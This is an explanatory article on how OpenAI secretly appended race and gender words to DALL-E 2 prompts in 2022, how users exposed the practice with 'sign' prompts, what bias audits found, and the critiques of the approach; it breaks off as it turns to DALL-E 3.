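# OpenAI's hidden addition of race and gender words to DALL-E 2 prompts in 2022

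## Why DALL-E 2 needed a correction

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced on 6 April 2022, generates images from a text description called a prompt. On 18 July 2022, in a short post titled *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make the generator's pictures of people more varied, but did not say how it worked. Users soon figured out that the company was adding words such as "black" and "female" to their prompts before the model received them.

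OpenAI had publicly described the underlying problem three months earlier. DALL-E 2 had a demographic bias, meaning it drew some groups far more often than others, or in stereotyped roles, when the prompt did not ask for it. The bias follows fairly directly from how the model turns a sentence into a picture.

### From a prompt to a picture

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2 as a chain of models. The first is CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into long lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Given the prompt "a firefighter", CLIP produces a text embedding. A second model, called the prior, then predicts an image embedding, the numbers CLIP might assign to a picture with that caption.

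The decoder, a diffusion model, generates the image. In training, it learned to remove random noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise over 250 steps, guided by the image embedding. The result is only 64 pixels on a side, so two more models enlarge it, first to 256 pixels and then to 1,024.

Ramesh and colleagues write the whole process as a product of probabilities:

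P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

Here y is the caption, x the picture and z its image embedding. The prior gives P(z | y), how likely each image embedding is given the caption. The decoder gives P(x | z, y), how likely each picture is given the embedding and the caption. Training fits both to captioned images, about 250 million of them for the version in the paper.

"A firefighter" is an underspecified prompt because it mentions a person but leaves out traits the picture must show, such as gender or race. The model has to fill them in based only on what tended to appear in training pictures with similar captions. Suppose eight in ten training pictures of chief executives show men. A model that has learned its data well will then draw a man about eight times in ten, so someone who asks for a page of chief executives will see mostly men.

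The output can also be more lopsided than the data. In the version that Ramesh and colleagues describe, the prior makes two candidate image embeddings for each prompt and keeps the one that CLIP scores as closer to the text. If CLIP always scored pictures of men as closer to "chief executive", a woman would appear only when both candidates were women. With the invented numbers above, that would happen 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), down from 20%. Ramesh and colleagues do not test for this worst case, but they call for more research on how the new architecture changes the way the model learns biases from its data.

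"Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents", the paper that introduced DALL-E 2, also reports that the model's images are more diverse than those of GLIDE, OpenAI's previous generator. Human judges who compared grids of images chose DALL-E 2's as more diverse about 70% of the time. But the differences the paper illustrates are in things like camera angle, colour and size, and the judges were not counting the race or gender of the people shown. Pictures of office workers could vary widely in pose, setting and lighting even if they all showed men of the same race.

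Two weaknesses of DALL-E 2 matter for what came later. It is bad at spelling. When a user requests a sign with a short phrase on it, the model tends to produce garbled lettering, probably because CLIP's embeddings do not record precisely how words are spelled. It also mixes up which adjective belongs to which object, so a request for a red cube on a blue cube may produce an image with the colours swapped. This makes it harder to steer the model by adding adjectives to prompts.

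### What OpenAI disclosed in April 2022

Along with the preview of DALL-E 2, OpenAI published *DALL·E 2 Preview Risks and Limitations*, a system card, which is a document that sets out a product's known risks and the safeguards against them. In it, Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry wrote that the model's outputs "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes" and could harm people by stereotyping or demeaning them, leaving them out, or giving them worse pictures than others get. They traced this bias to the training data and the way the model is trained.

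Most of the card's examples were jobs. The prompt "flight attendant" produced images of women, and "builder" produced images of men. According to *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, a Vice article that a user named Paul reposted on OpenAI's forum, "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women. Fawzi makes a milder claim in *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter issue on the launch, saying that the chief executives were mostly men and the nurses mostly women. Fawzi also cites an example from the card that isn't about jobs, which is that the model drew Western weddings, restaurants and homes by default.

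Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that OpenAI invited 23 external researchers in February 2022 to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, and that one of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users in at first. Early tests by these researchers and OpenAI showed that the model tended to show white men by default, sexualised women and repeated racial stereotypes, according to an extract from a May 2022 Wired article in the Machine Learning Times.

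OpenAI had documented the bias itself. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the company's own card among its reports on DALL-E 2's biased output. But the company lacked a remedy. Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer to bias, and that much of the work for the time being was to be open with users about the bias that remained.

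### The repair in the training data

OpenAI had by then dealt with one part of the problem, a part it had created itself. Before training DALL-E 2, the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the data so that the model would not learn to draw them. OpenAI described the procedure in a post on its "pre-training mitigations", the changes it made to the data before training. Engineers set image classifiers to catch nearly all the bad pictures, even though this meant discarding many harmless ones. They reasoned that it is much easier to teach a model missing material later than to make it unlearn something. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

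To check the filtering's effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data generated less explicit material, as intended, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the other generated almost exclusively men.

OpenAI suggested two possible reasons why its filter for sexual content removed more images of women than of men. The original data may have shown women in sexualised settings more often, so even a filter that worked correctly would remove more images of them. Alternatively, or in addition, the classifiers may have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women too readily.

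The engineers measured the filter's effect across the whole dataset by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have ended up with about 48% of the mentions and "man" with 52%. That shift seems too small to explain, on its own, why the model's chief executives were nearly all men. Perhaps the losses were heavier in some kinds of picture than in others, or perhaps the model exaggerated a modest change in its data, but the word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

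The remedy was reweighting, which makes some training images count more than others so that the model learns a different balance. OpenAI illustrated this with a dataset of 1,000 cat photos and 1,000 dog photos, and a filter that wrongly removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. A model trained on the remaining 500 cats and 250 dogs will draw too many cats. The engineers could correct this by doubling the loss, the error score that training reduces, on every dog photo. This has the same effect as showing the model each dog photo twice, so the 250 dogs count as much as the 500 cats.

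Real photographs do not come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI needed a way to calculate the weights automatically. It trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. An image's weight is the predicted probability of "unfiltered" divided by that of "filtered". If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, because pictures like it have become four times scarcer. In the cats-and-dogs case, the formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, the same two-to-one ratio as before. The engineers deliberately kept this classifier weak because a strong one might have learned to reproduce the filter's exact decisions, and they wanted it to detect only the broad kinds of picture that had gone missing.

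Reweighting worked by OpenAI's own measure. Afterward, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed by about 1% from those in the unfiltered data. OpenAI also trained a filtered model further with the new weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts that had gone wrong.

But the unfiltered model is a poor standard of fairness. If the dataset in the example had started with 1,600 cats and 400 dogs, the same filter would have left 800 cats and 100 dogs. Counting each dog twice would then restore the original ratio of four to one. This kind of reweighting removes the bias that the filter added but keeps the bias that was already in the data. For "a ceo", it would probably change the results from "almost exclusively men" back to "more men than women". OpenAI called bias in the original data a difficult problem, part social and part technical, and said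 it was outside the scope of the post.

### Three places to intervene

A company that wants to go further can change the training data, the trained model or the prompt, and the costs differ greatly.

Changing the data is the most thorough correction and the slowest. Someone has to decide what the right balance is for every subject, from chief executives and nurses to weddings, and then find or label enough pictures to reach it. Giving existing pictures more weight in training could make up for missing ones only up to a point. OpenAI found that its models tended to copy training images that had many near-duplicates in the data. Since a large weight has the same effect as repetition, a model trained on a few heavily weighted pictures of female builders might well produce near-copies of them. The model then has to be retrained on the new data. Ramesh and colleagues trained the decoder, which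 has 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), for 800,000 steps of 2,048 images each. That is about 1.6 billion images, or more than six passes over the dataset. They trained the prior on about 2.5 billion. The production version had a larger dataset and longer training. Retraining on that scale ties up a great deal of expensive hardware, and a new model needs a new round of safety tests before anyone can use it.

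Adjusting the trained model is cheaper. Engineers can fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of images or on people's ratings of its output. OpenAI listed both methods among the approaches it was working on. It would have to pay for the curated images, the raters and a shorter period of computing. Changing the model's parameters can also affect prompts that nobody had in mind, so the model would need fresh testing. The remark about how hard it is to make a model forget applies here too.

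Editing the prompt takes very little time or money. It is a system-level change, which alters the software around a model but not the trained model itself. It needs no new images or training run, only a rule for when to add words and which ones to add. The company can switch it on in a day, alter it the next day and remove it if it goes wrong. But the model keeps its associations, so the software has to correct for them every time somebody asks for a picture of a person.

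### From preview to paid product

Correcting DALL-E 2's biases was not very urgent in April 2022, because OpenAI could ask its few users for restraint. According to Vox, about 400 people had access, a mix of OpenAI staff, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists, and they could not use the images commercially. On 18 May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that early users had made over three million images, and that OpenAI had asked them not to share realistic images that included faces while it worked on the biases the model had inherited. Jang thought the request had been effective. OpenAI now planned to admit up to 1,000 new users a week.

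Brundage told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were keen to get DALL-E 2 out because they could see others catching up.

On 20 July, two days after OpenAI announced the new technique, its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) said the company would invite one million people from its waiting list over the coming weeks. At the rate of invitations in May, that would have taken about nineteen years. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each month after that. Each credit paid for one prompt, which produced four pictures. A further 115 credits cost $15, or about three cents a picture. Buyers could now sell what they made, and users had told OpenAI they were planning children's books, newsletters and storyboards for films.

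OpenAI could hardly expect a million customers with plans like these to follow a polite request about faces, and it could not retrain the model in the days before launch. It may have had other reasons that it did not share, but changing the prompts was the obvious choice given the cost and timing. The beta announcement listed the new technique among its safety improvements, under the heading "Reducing bias", and gave "CEO" as an example of a prompt that would trigger it.

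## How the words were added and how users found them

OpenAI described the new technique in two sentences in its post of 18 July. The company applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", and wanted the people in DALL-E 2's images to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Early users had flagged biased images, which helped OpenAI shape and evaluate the technique, and an internal evaluation had gone well. OpenAI did not mention in that post, or in the beta announcement two days later, that it was changing what users had typed.

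The phrase "system level" suggested that OpenAI had not changed the trained model. But several parts of the software around the model could have made the pictures more varied. For instance, OpenAI might have generated twenty pictures for each prompt and shown users the four that differed most. According to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022), an essay on race in DALL-E 2's images, someone comparing pictures from before and after 18 July would have seen a more even mix of gender and race. That person could only assume, wrongly, that OpenAI had found a better way of sampling pictures from the model or had changed what the model had learned.

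### How the insertion worked

OpenAI did not publish the procedure, but users' tests and the company's later statements to journalists are enough to reconstruct it in outline.

The software first checks whether the prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender. "A firefighter" does, but "a bowl of soup" and "a Black female firefighter" do not and should be left unchanged. If the prompt does, the software picks a race and gender at random and adds words for them, which Offert and Phan say go at the end of the prompt. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, published in September 2022, gives the example of "a photo of a teacher", to which the software might add "woman" or "Black".

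The longer prompt then goes to DALL-E 2, which handles it like any other. The added word should move the prompt's text embedding closer to pictures of women, or of Black people. The user gets four pictures and no indication that the prompt has changed.

The software has to choose the words at random, because adding "female" to every request for a chief executive would produce images of only women instead of only men.

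In the notation of the previous section, the unaided model draws picture x for prompt y with probability P(x | y). With the insertion, this becomes a weighted average over the words that the software might add:

P_new(x | y) = Σ q(w) × P(x | y + w)

Here w is the added word or phrase, or nothing, y + w is the prompt with w on the end, and q(w) is the chance that the software picks w. Training fixed the second factor, P(x | y + w), so OpenAI controls only q, which it can change in minutes. It can add "female" more often, but it can't change how the model draws a female chief executive.

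Researchers have since tried a similar method openly. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 added any missing race or gender to prompts before they reached the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. This drastically reduced the generator's race and gender biases.

For their main method, AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned twelve variants of the generator, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the software choose one at random. This also worked well, but it required twelve sets of training pictures covering 21 professions, and twelve rounds of fine-tuning. One advantage over OpenAI's method is that it leaves the prompt unchanged, so no added words can appear in the picture.

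### The sign test

Users found a way to make DALL-E 2 write the added words in its pictures. The prompt "a person holding a sign that says" stops before giving the sign's text. Because it mentions a person without a race or gender, the software adds a word such as "black", and the model receives "a person holding a sign that says black". The added word was meant to describe the person, but because it follows "says", it becomes the text of the sign.

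Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried this prompt and two variations, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). The original prompt produced a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The second prompt asked for the same scene as pixel art and produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". The third asked for pixel art of a stick figure with the unfinished sign and produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE" below. In all three pictures the person matched the lettering, as one would expect if the same word had influenced both.

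Others had reached the same conclusion within hours of OpenAI's post. Offert and Phan report that Andy Baio, a Twitter user, tried the prompt "a sign that spells" on 18 July. Baio got pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female", and concluded that OpenAI was appending such words to some prompts. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented the same day that OpenAI appeared to be secretly editing prompts to add words like "black" or "female". In August the AI ethics researcher Casey Fiesler explained the trick on TikTok. According to The Daily Beast, the added words appeared on the signs only occasionally.

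The pictures were stronger evidence of added words than the model's other odd images because they contained coherent text. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that unexpected images are common with this kind of machine learning but rarely contain coherent text "unless it's in the prompt".

DALL-E 2's bad spelling supports the view that the words came from hidden additions to prompts. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022), an early user called Swimmer963 reported after days of experiments that the model could spell a word correctly only by coincidence, apart from "STOP" on a stop sign. Since it garbled words that people had asked for, it was very unlikely to produce "FEMALE" by accident. It was even less likely that its accidental words would so often refer to race and gender.

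Such words might have got onto the signs in other ways. The training data probably included photographs of protesters with placards about race, so "BLACK" might be a likely word for any sign a person is holding. But this doesn't explain "FEMALE", or the caption under a stick figure. The model might also have been labelling its own pictures, writing "FEMALE" because it had drawn a woman. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, found that some of the model's apparent gibberish had a meaning. For example, the prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to produce birds, but this is very different from labelling people in plain English.

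The sign tests were uncontrolled, and people share their most striking pictures and leave out the dull ones. A controlled test would have run the same unfinished prompts many times before and after 18 July and counted the words. New Scientist wanted to run its own tests, but OpenAI declined to give it access to DALL-E 2. A sign with "FEMALE" on it is good evidence of an added word, but a sign covered in gibberish doesn't show that the software left the prompt unchanged, since the model may have misspelled the addition.

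Offert and Phan repeated the test in October 2023 and describe the results in a longer version of their essay, also called *A sign that spells* (2024). For the prompt "A lawyer holding a sign that spells", DALL-E 2 produced a sign with garbled letters, which they read as "East Asia". On its own this would be weaker evidence than Zhang's pictures, because a reader who expects to find a region or a race in garbled letters may well find one. But OpenAI had confirmed the method by then, and the picture suggests that it was still in use fifteen months after the announcement.

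### What OpenAI confirmed, and what it kept to itself

OpenAI first confirmed the additions within about a week of the announcement, when a spokesperson told New Scientist that the company modified prompts if they were "underspecified". When a prompt described a generic person without giving a gender or race, the system would add them, "with weights based on the world's population".

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022. That day, The Verge's *OpenAI's image generator DALL-E is available for anyone to use immediately* reported that DALL-E invisibly inserted phrases like "Black man" and "Asian woman" into prompts that did not specify gender or ethnicity, and that OpenAI had confirmed this. About 1.5 million people were using the generator by then and were making more than two million images a day.

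These statements confirmed that OpenAI was adding words, but the company did not publish the list. The signs and The Verge's examples give a partial list, which includes the place names "Africa" and "East Asia" as well as "black", "Asian", "female" and "male". None of these accounts mentions a sign with "white" on it. That may be chance, since they give only examples, or OpenAI may have left the word out because the model already drew plenty of white people when prompts didn't specify race.

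OpenAI did not say exactly how often it added each word. For gender, "based on the world's population" presumably means about half and half. Race is much harder, because there is no worldwide census of race and countries divide people into different categories. If OpenAI went by region instead, around six in ten of the inserted race words would refer to Asia, because about 60% of people live there. AlDahoul and colleagues avoided the question by giving each of their six races an equal share, which is easy to compute but doesn't match any actual population.

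OpenAI's rule for choosing which prompts to change is also unknown. Its phrase "does not specify race or gender" could mean that both are missing or that either one is, so it is unclear whether "a woman reading" would have a race added. Baio's prompt, which Offert and Phan quote as "A sign that spells", doesn't mention a person, yet the words still appeared. The software may have used a cruder test than whether a prompt described a person, or it may sometimes have made mistakes.

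OpenAI did not disclose what share of prompts it changed. Baio thought it changed only some. The added words appeared only occasionally on signs in the images, which fits his view, but the same would happen if OpenAI changed every eligible prompt and the model usually failed to spell the added words.

### How much difference a random word makes

The share has a large effect on what users see. Suppose, to use an invented number, that DALL-E 2 without added words draws a man for "CEO" 95% of the time. A user who enters that prompt gets four pictures. If each is drawn independently, all four will show men 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

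If the software adds "male" or "female" to the prompt with equal chances, choosing separately for each picture, and every picture matches the added word, then each picture is as likely to show a woman as a man. The chance that all four pictures show men falls to 6%.

If the software adds a word for only half the pictures, the chance of a man in any one of them is an average of the two cases:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

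All four pictures on a page would then show men 28% of the time. So even a rule that leaves half the pictures unchanged would remove about two thirds of the all-male pages, although nearly three quarters of the chief executives would still be men.

It also matters whether the software makes a new choice for each picture or one choice for the whole prompt, but OpenAI did not disclose which it does.

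| What the software does | Chance that one picture shows a man | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing | 95% | 81% |
| Draws a word for every picture | 50% | 6% |
| Draws a word for a random half of the pictures | 72.5% | 28% |
| Changes half of the prompts, drawing a word for each of their pictures | 72.5% | 44% |
| Draws one word per prompt and uses it for all four pictures | 50% | 50% |

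Under the rule in the last row, each user would see either four men or four women. Over thousands of prompts, the rule would still produce equal numbers of men and women, and OpenAI could truthfully report that balance.

The assumption that the model always follows the prompt is slightly wrong, but the error makes little difference here. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (a 2023 study of bias in image generators) found that when a prompt specified a man or a woman in some occupation, 5% of DALL-E 2's images showed the opposite gender. If those errors were equally common in both directions, they would cancel out. If they all showed a man in place of a woman, men would make up 55% of the images instead of 50%, and the chance of getting four men in four images would rise from 6% to 9%.

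## What the insertion fixed and what critics objected to

OpenAI published only one number on how well the technique worked. In its 18 July post, it reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL-E 2's images "included people of diverse backgrounds" after the change. It did not give the share who had said so before.

The twelvefold increase means very little without the share of users who reported diversity before the change. If that share rose from 1% to 12%, nearly nine users in ten still saw no diversity. If it rose from 8% to 96%, the problem was almost gone. We can infer little from the number except that the earlier share was at most 8.3%, because twelve times anything larger would be more than 100%.

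The word "included" is also a weak test. Suppose the original model draws a man for "CEO" 98% of the time, and a user counts a set of four pictures as diverse if at least one shows a woman. Only 8% of sets would count as diverse. If the software then chose "male" or "female" at random for every picture, 94% would, which happens to be a twelvefold rise. Even if women appeared in only a quarter of the pictures, 68% of sets would count. OpenAI did not say how many users took part, which prompts they judged, or whether they knew which pictures came from the new system.

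The Daily Beast reported that the prompt "CEO" had produced images of almost exclusively white men before the update and a much more diverse group afterwards, though the pictures it printed to illustrate this came from OpenAI.

### What outside audits found

Researchers outside OpenAI were soon counting the people in DALL-E 2's pictures, and at first sight their results contradict each other.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (*Stable Bias*, 2023) asked DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion for a "photo portrait" of someone in each of 146 professions. They did not want to label invented people by race and gender, so they made a second set of 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity or both. They sorted this second set into groups by appearance and checked which group each profession picture most resembled.

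Offert and Phan cite the study's best-known result, that the people in DALL-E 2's pictures for prompts such as "CEO" or "director" looked white and male 97% of the time. More exactly, 97% of the pictures fell into a group made up mostly of images from prompts for white men and prompts that left out race or gender.

Luccioni and colleagues also divided the professions into fifths by the share of their US workers who are women. The table gives the share of pictures that fell into groups associated with the word "woman".

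| Professions, by share of women | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 56.3% |

DALL-E 2 did worst in every row. It also did badly on race. In the professions with the most Black workers, they made up 22% of the workforce, but only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into groups associated with the word "Black".

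Two Microsoft researchers, Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi, found much the same in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*. They collected 50 pictures for each neutral prompt and paid three people to label each one. For "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's pictures showed men and at least 70% showed white people. Almost none of the chief executives or computer programmers it drew were women, and it drew no Black people for 72% of the occupations. In a later audit, *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), Black people made up 2% of DALL-E 2's occupational portraits, compared with 12.6% of US workers.

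In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave DALL-E 2 prompts that mentioned occupations. The people in the resulting pictures had a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, which the researchers credited to OpenAI's "guardrails" against stereotyping.

### Whether the insertion was running

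The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the researchers used DALL-E 2 in different ways. Luccioni and colleagues, like Naik and Nushi, used the API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to the model. When OpenAI opened the API to the public on 3 November, its announcement, *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), gave filters for hate symbols and gore as examples of "built-in mitigations" but did not mention the diversity technique. Luccioni and colleagues had read the speculation about hidden words and warned that they could not control for any such words, or even be sure that they were using the same model from one day to the next.

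The insertion seems to have been off in the API, or to have rarely taken effect. If the software had been adding "male" or "female" to every prompt with equal chances, every figure in the table's DALL-E 2 column should be close to 50%. "CEO" was OpenAI's example of a prompt that would trigger the technique, yet Naik and Nushi got almost no women for it. Nobody in their 50 pictures of a "person" looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. Nearly three in ten of the world's people live in East or Southeast Asia, so if the software had chosen a race for every picture according to world population, about 14 of the 50 people should have looked East or Southeast Asian.

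This is strong evidence against a rule that changed every eligible prompt, but it can't rule out one that changed a few.

Bianchi and colleagues do not name the interface they used, but they probably made their pictures on the DALL-E 2 website, where OpenAI had confirmed that it was adding words. They write that all their DALL-E 2 examples appeared on "the first page of results", which sounds more like the website than the API. The timing also suggests the website. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes* on 9 November 2022 that the study had come out that week, within days of the API's opening.

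If so, the audits are compatible, because users of the website got varied chief executives while companies that built products on the API got the uncorrected model. Sending the same prompts through both on the same day would have tested this directly. Without such a test, the API audits are better evidence of what the insertion had to correct than of how well it worked, so *Stable Bias* cannot show that the insertion failed. Bianchi and colleagues saw varied occupations but did not count them, so their findings do not show how often the insertion succeeded.

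### What an added word can change

Naik and Nushi's tests of explicit race or gender words are informative even if the insertion was off, because the model handles a word the same way whether the user or OpenAI's software supplied it. They collected 250 pictures per prompt and used software to classify the faces.

DALL-E 2 usually followed the gender and race words in a prompt. About 5% of its pictures showed the wrong gender. Race words also failed sometimes, and at least 9% of the pictures for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" showed white people. Stable Diffusion was less reliable and drew men in 24% of its pictures of "a female police officer". An inserted word should therefore work fairly well in DALL-E 2, at least for the trait it names.

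But adding a gender word can change more than gender. The prompt "an announcer" mostly produced men, while "a female announcer" produced women who mostly looked East Asian, so correcting the gender skew introduced a racial one. By a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, these pictures were also less like real photographs than those of male announcers. The pattern was fairly general, with more realistic pictures of men as chief executives and roofers, and of women as nurses. Naik and Nushi thought a lack of variety in DALL-E 2's pictures might be one of the main reasons for the worse scores. Adding a race word too might restore some variety.

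Adding race or gender words cannot correct some other stereotypes. When Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for an African man standing next to a house, the house was simpler and more worn than the one it drew for an American man. The prompt already gives a race or nationality and a gender, so the software has nothing to add, and the stereotype is in the house. When they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the image showed a visibly disabled woman who appeared to be listening to someone else, but when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it showed the woman leading the meeting.

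The prompts "a happy couple" and "a happy family" produced couples of a man and a woman. Adding "Black" or "Asian" to those prompts might change the couple's appearance, but it would not produce a same-sex couple. Naik and Nushi found a similar default in scenes of everyday life. When the prompt named no country, DALL-E 2's pictures were closer to its pictures of the United States or Germany than to those of Nigeria, Ethiopia or Papua New Guinea.

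Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples and gave no counts for DALL-E 2, so their work can't establish how common these pictures were. The examples still show that a generator can draw a balanced set of chief executives while drawing stereotyped homes and families.

### Objections to adding words

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the update was "a sticking plaster" that made the model seem less biased without changing the culture that produced its training data. Casey Fiesler, the researcher who had explained the sign trick on TikTok, told The Daily Beast that the update was a band-aid and that the bias was still "in the innards of DALL-E".

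The critics were right about the mechanism, but Fiesler also thought the change was better than nothing, because people see only the output. A child looking at a picture book is affected by who the doctors in it are, even if the model drew them that way only because of an added word.

This reply is convincing where the insertion runs and works, but the insertion doesn't help people who use the model without it, as API users may have done. Naik and Nushi point out that the bias in neutral prompts also matters when other software uses a model's embeddings directly, for example to classify pictures. In that case there may be no image prompt to add a word to.

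Wachter's objection applies to almost any technical remedy. Retraining DALL-E 2 on a perfectly balanced dataset would not change the culture either, and it would have cost far more and taken much longer. In July 2022, the realistic alternative was to give a million people access with no correction. But a stopgap becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, and Offert and Phan's sign test suggests that OpenAI was still adding words in October 2023. Fiesler had suspected that OpenAI was already working on the training data. In April 2024, Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* still left open whether changing prompts would be enough or whether developers could fix the data.

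Offert and Phan object that the method changes the user's request: "OpenAI did not fix the model but the user." They argue that DALL-E 2 accurately reproduced the whiteness of Western visual culture, so the white faces were not an error, and that people say "bias" when they find "whiteness" too uncomfortable to say. In their view, OpenAI treated the model as more or less finished and tried to improve the user's words instead. They regard this as a self-serving kind of anti-racism that arrived just as DALL-E 2 became a commercial product and that conceals injustice instead of confronting it.

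The critics concede that the pictures improved. Their slogan overstates how specific the user's request was. Someone who types "a firefighter" has not asked for a white man, and if the software doesn't determine who appears, the training data will. A user who wants a white man can ask for one, and the software should then leave the prompt unchanged. OpenAI's commercial motive is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't make the pictures worse.

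Problems arise when a prompt determines who should appear without naming a race or gender. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), a study that tests whether image generators add diversity where it fits, contrasts "firewoman", where the word gives the gender, with "pope", where the model has to rely on what it has learned about popes. A rule that looked only for race and gender words would treat "pope" the same as "firefighter". The study found that existing methods of diversifying images often produce implausible results, especially for historical or culturally specific prompts, a failure that became widely known through Google's Gemini in 2024.

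*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) is named for this loss of accuracy. To measure it, the researchers asked two generators for the faces of people who took part in historical events, with and without a request for "diverse gender" or "racial groups". The problem is serious, but it lies in the rule for when to add words. *Beyond Overcorrection* achieved a better balance by rewriting prompts to suit their context.

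A company that adds words also has to decide how often to add each one, and some people object to giving it that power. Fiesler told The Daily Beast that her videos always attract commenters who ask why AI shouldn't reflect reality, since there are more male scientists than female ones. One answer is that the uncorrected model didn't reflect reality. Women hold about 29% of chief executive jobs in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Naik and Nushi found almost no women in DALL-E 2's pictures of chief executives. Bianchi and colleagues found a similar problem in Stable Diffusion. A pre-trained model classified 99% of the software developers in its pictures as white, while 56% of real software developers in the United States are white.

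Fiesler answered by asking, "what's wrong with reflecting a better world than what we have?" That is a fair reply to someone who thinks pictures must match labour statistics. Naik and Nushi use those statistics as a benchmark, but they also warn that matching them would not make a model fair and that the statistics describe only one country. Fiesler's question still leaves open who should choose the better world. OpenAI chose weights based on the world's population, which is a defensible default for a product with users in many countries but odd for many individual pictures. If the race words followed those weights, an author in Lagos who wanted a picture of a teacher for a local story would get an Asian teacher more often than an African one.

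If OpenAI switched the insertion off, the race and gender of the people in the images would depend on the training data. OpenAI had also selected and filtered that data, so the result would still not be neutral. The more practical demand is that the company tell users what the default is and let them change it, and OpenAI did neither.

### Objections to hiding them

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that companies were developing very consequential models with "quite a lot of secrecy", which made it hard for the public to judge how good the models were or how much bias they had inherited. If a company was not open about its method, she said, people would always speculate about what it had done and how it could have done better.

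The audits support her point. Luccioni and colleagues compared three generators across 146 professions and could not tell whether one of them was receiving their prompts unchanged. Bianchi and colleagues complained that they did not know which kinds of bias OpenAI's guardrails were meant to cover. OpenAI could have cleared up much of this uncertainty with a sentence in the API's documentation.

Eryk Salvaggio later named the practice "shadow prompting", a term Offert and Phan adopted. The term covers both adding words and hiding them from users, but a company can add words without hiding them. OpenAI could have printed the full prompt under each picture, with a button to remove the added words. The model would have received the same text and drawn the same range of people, and a user whose picture included a sign reading "FEMALE" would have known that the word came from the added text.

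OpenAI announced the change on the first day and soon confirmed the added words, so it was not completely secretive. It could also have pointed to web search, where expanding queries is a common way to diversify results, as Naik and Nushi note. But a search engine returns existing pages for the user to choose from, while DALL-E 2 made new pictures and charged a credit for each prompt. Customers who wanted to understand a picture or adjust their prompt and try again were working from a different text than the one the model had received.

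## What later image generators did with the same idea

OpenAI kept adding words to prompts in its next image generator, DALL-E 3, but let users read them. When OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, users asked ChatGPT for a picture, the language model GPT-4 wrote one or more longer prompts, and only those went to DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) calls this prompt rewriting "prompt transformation."

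In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) gives the example of a request for a "super posh pelican" at the Monaco Grand Prix, which became four prompts, one each for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. Clicking on a picture showed its prompt.

### Why ChatGPT rewrote prompts

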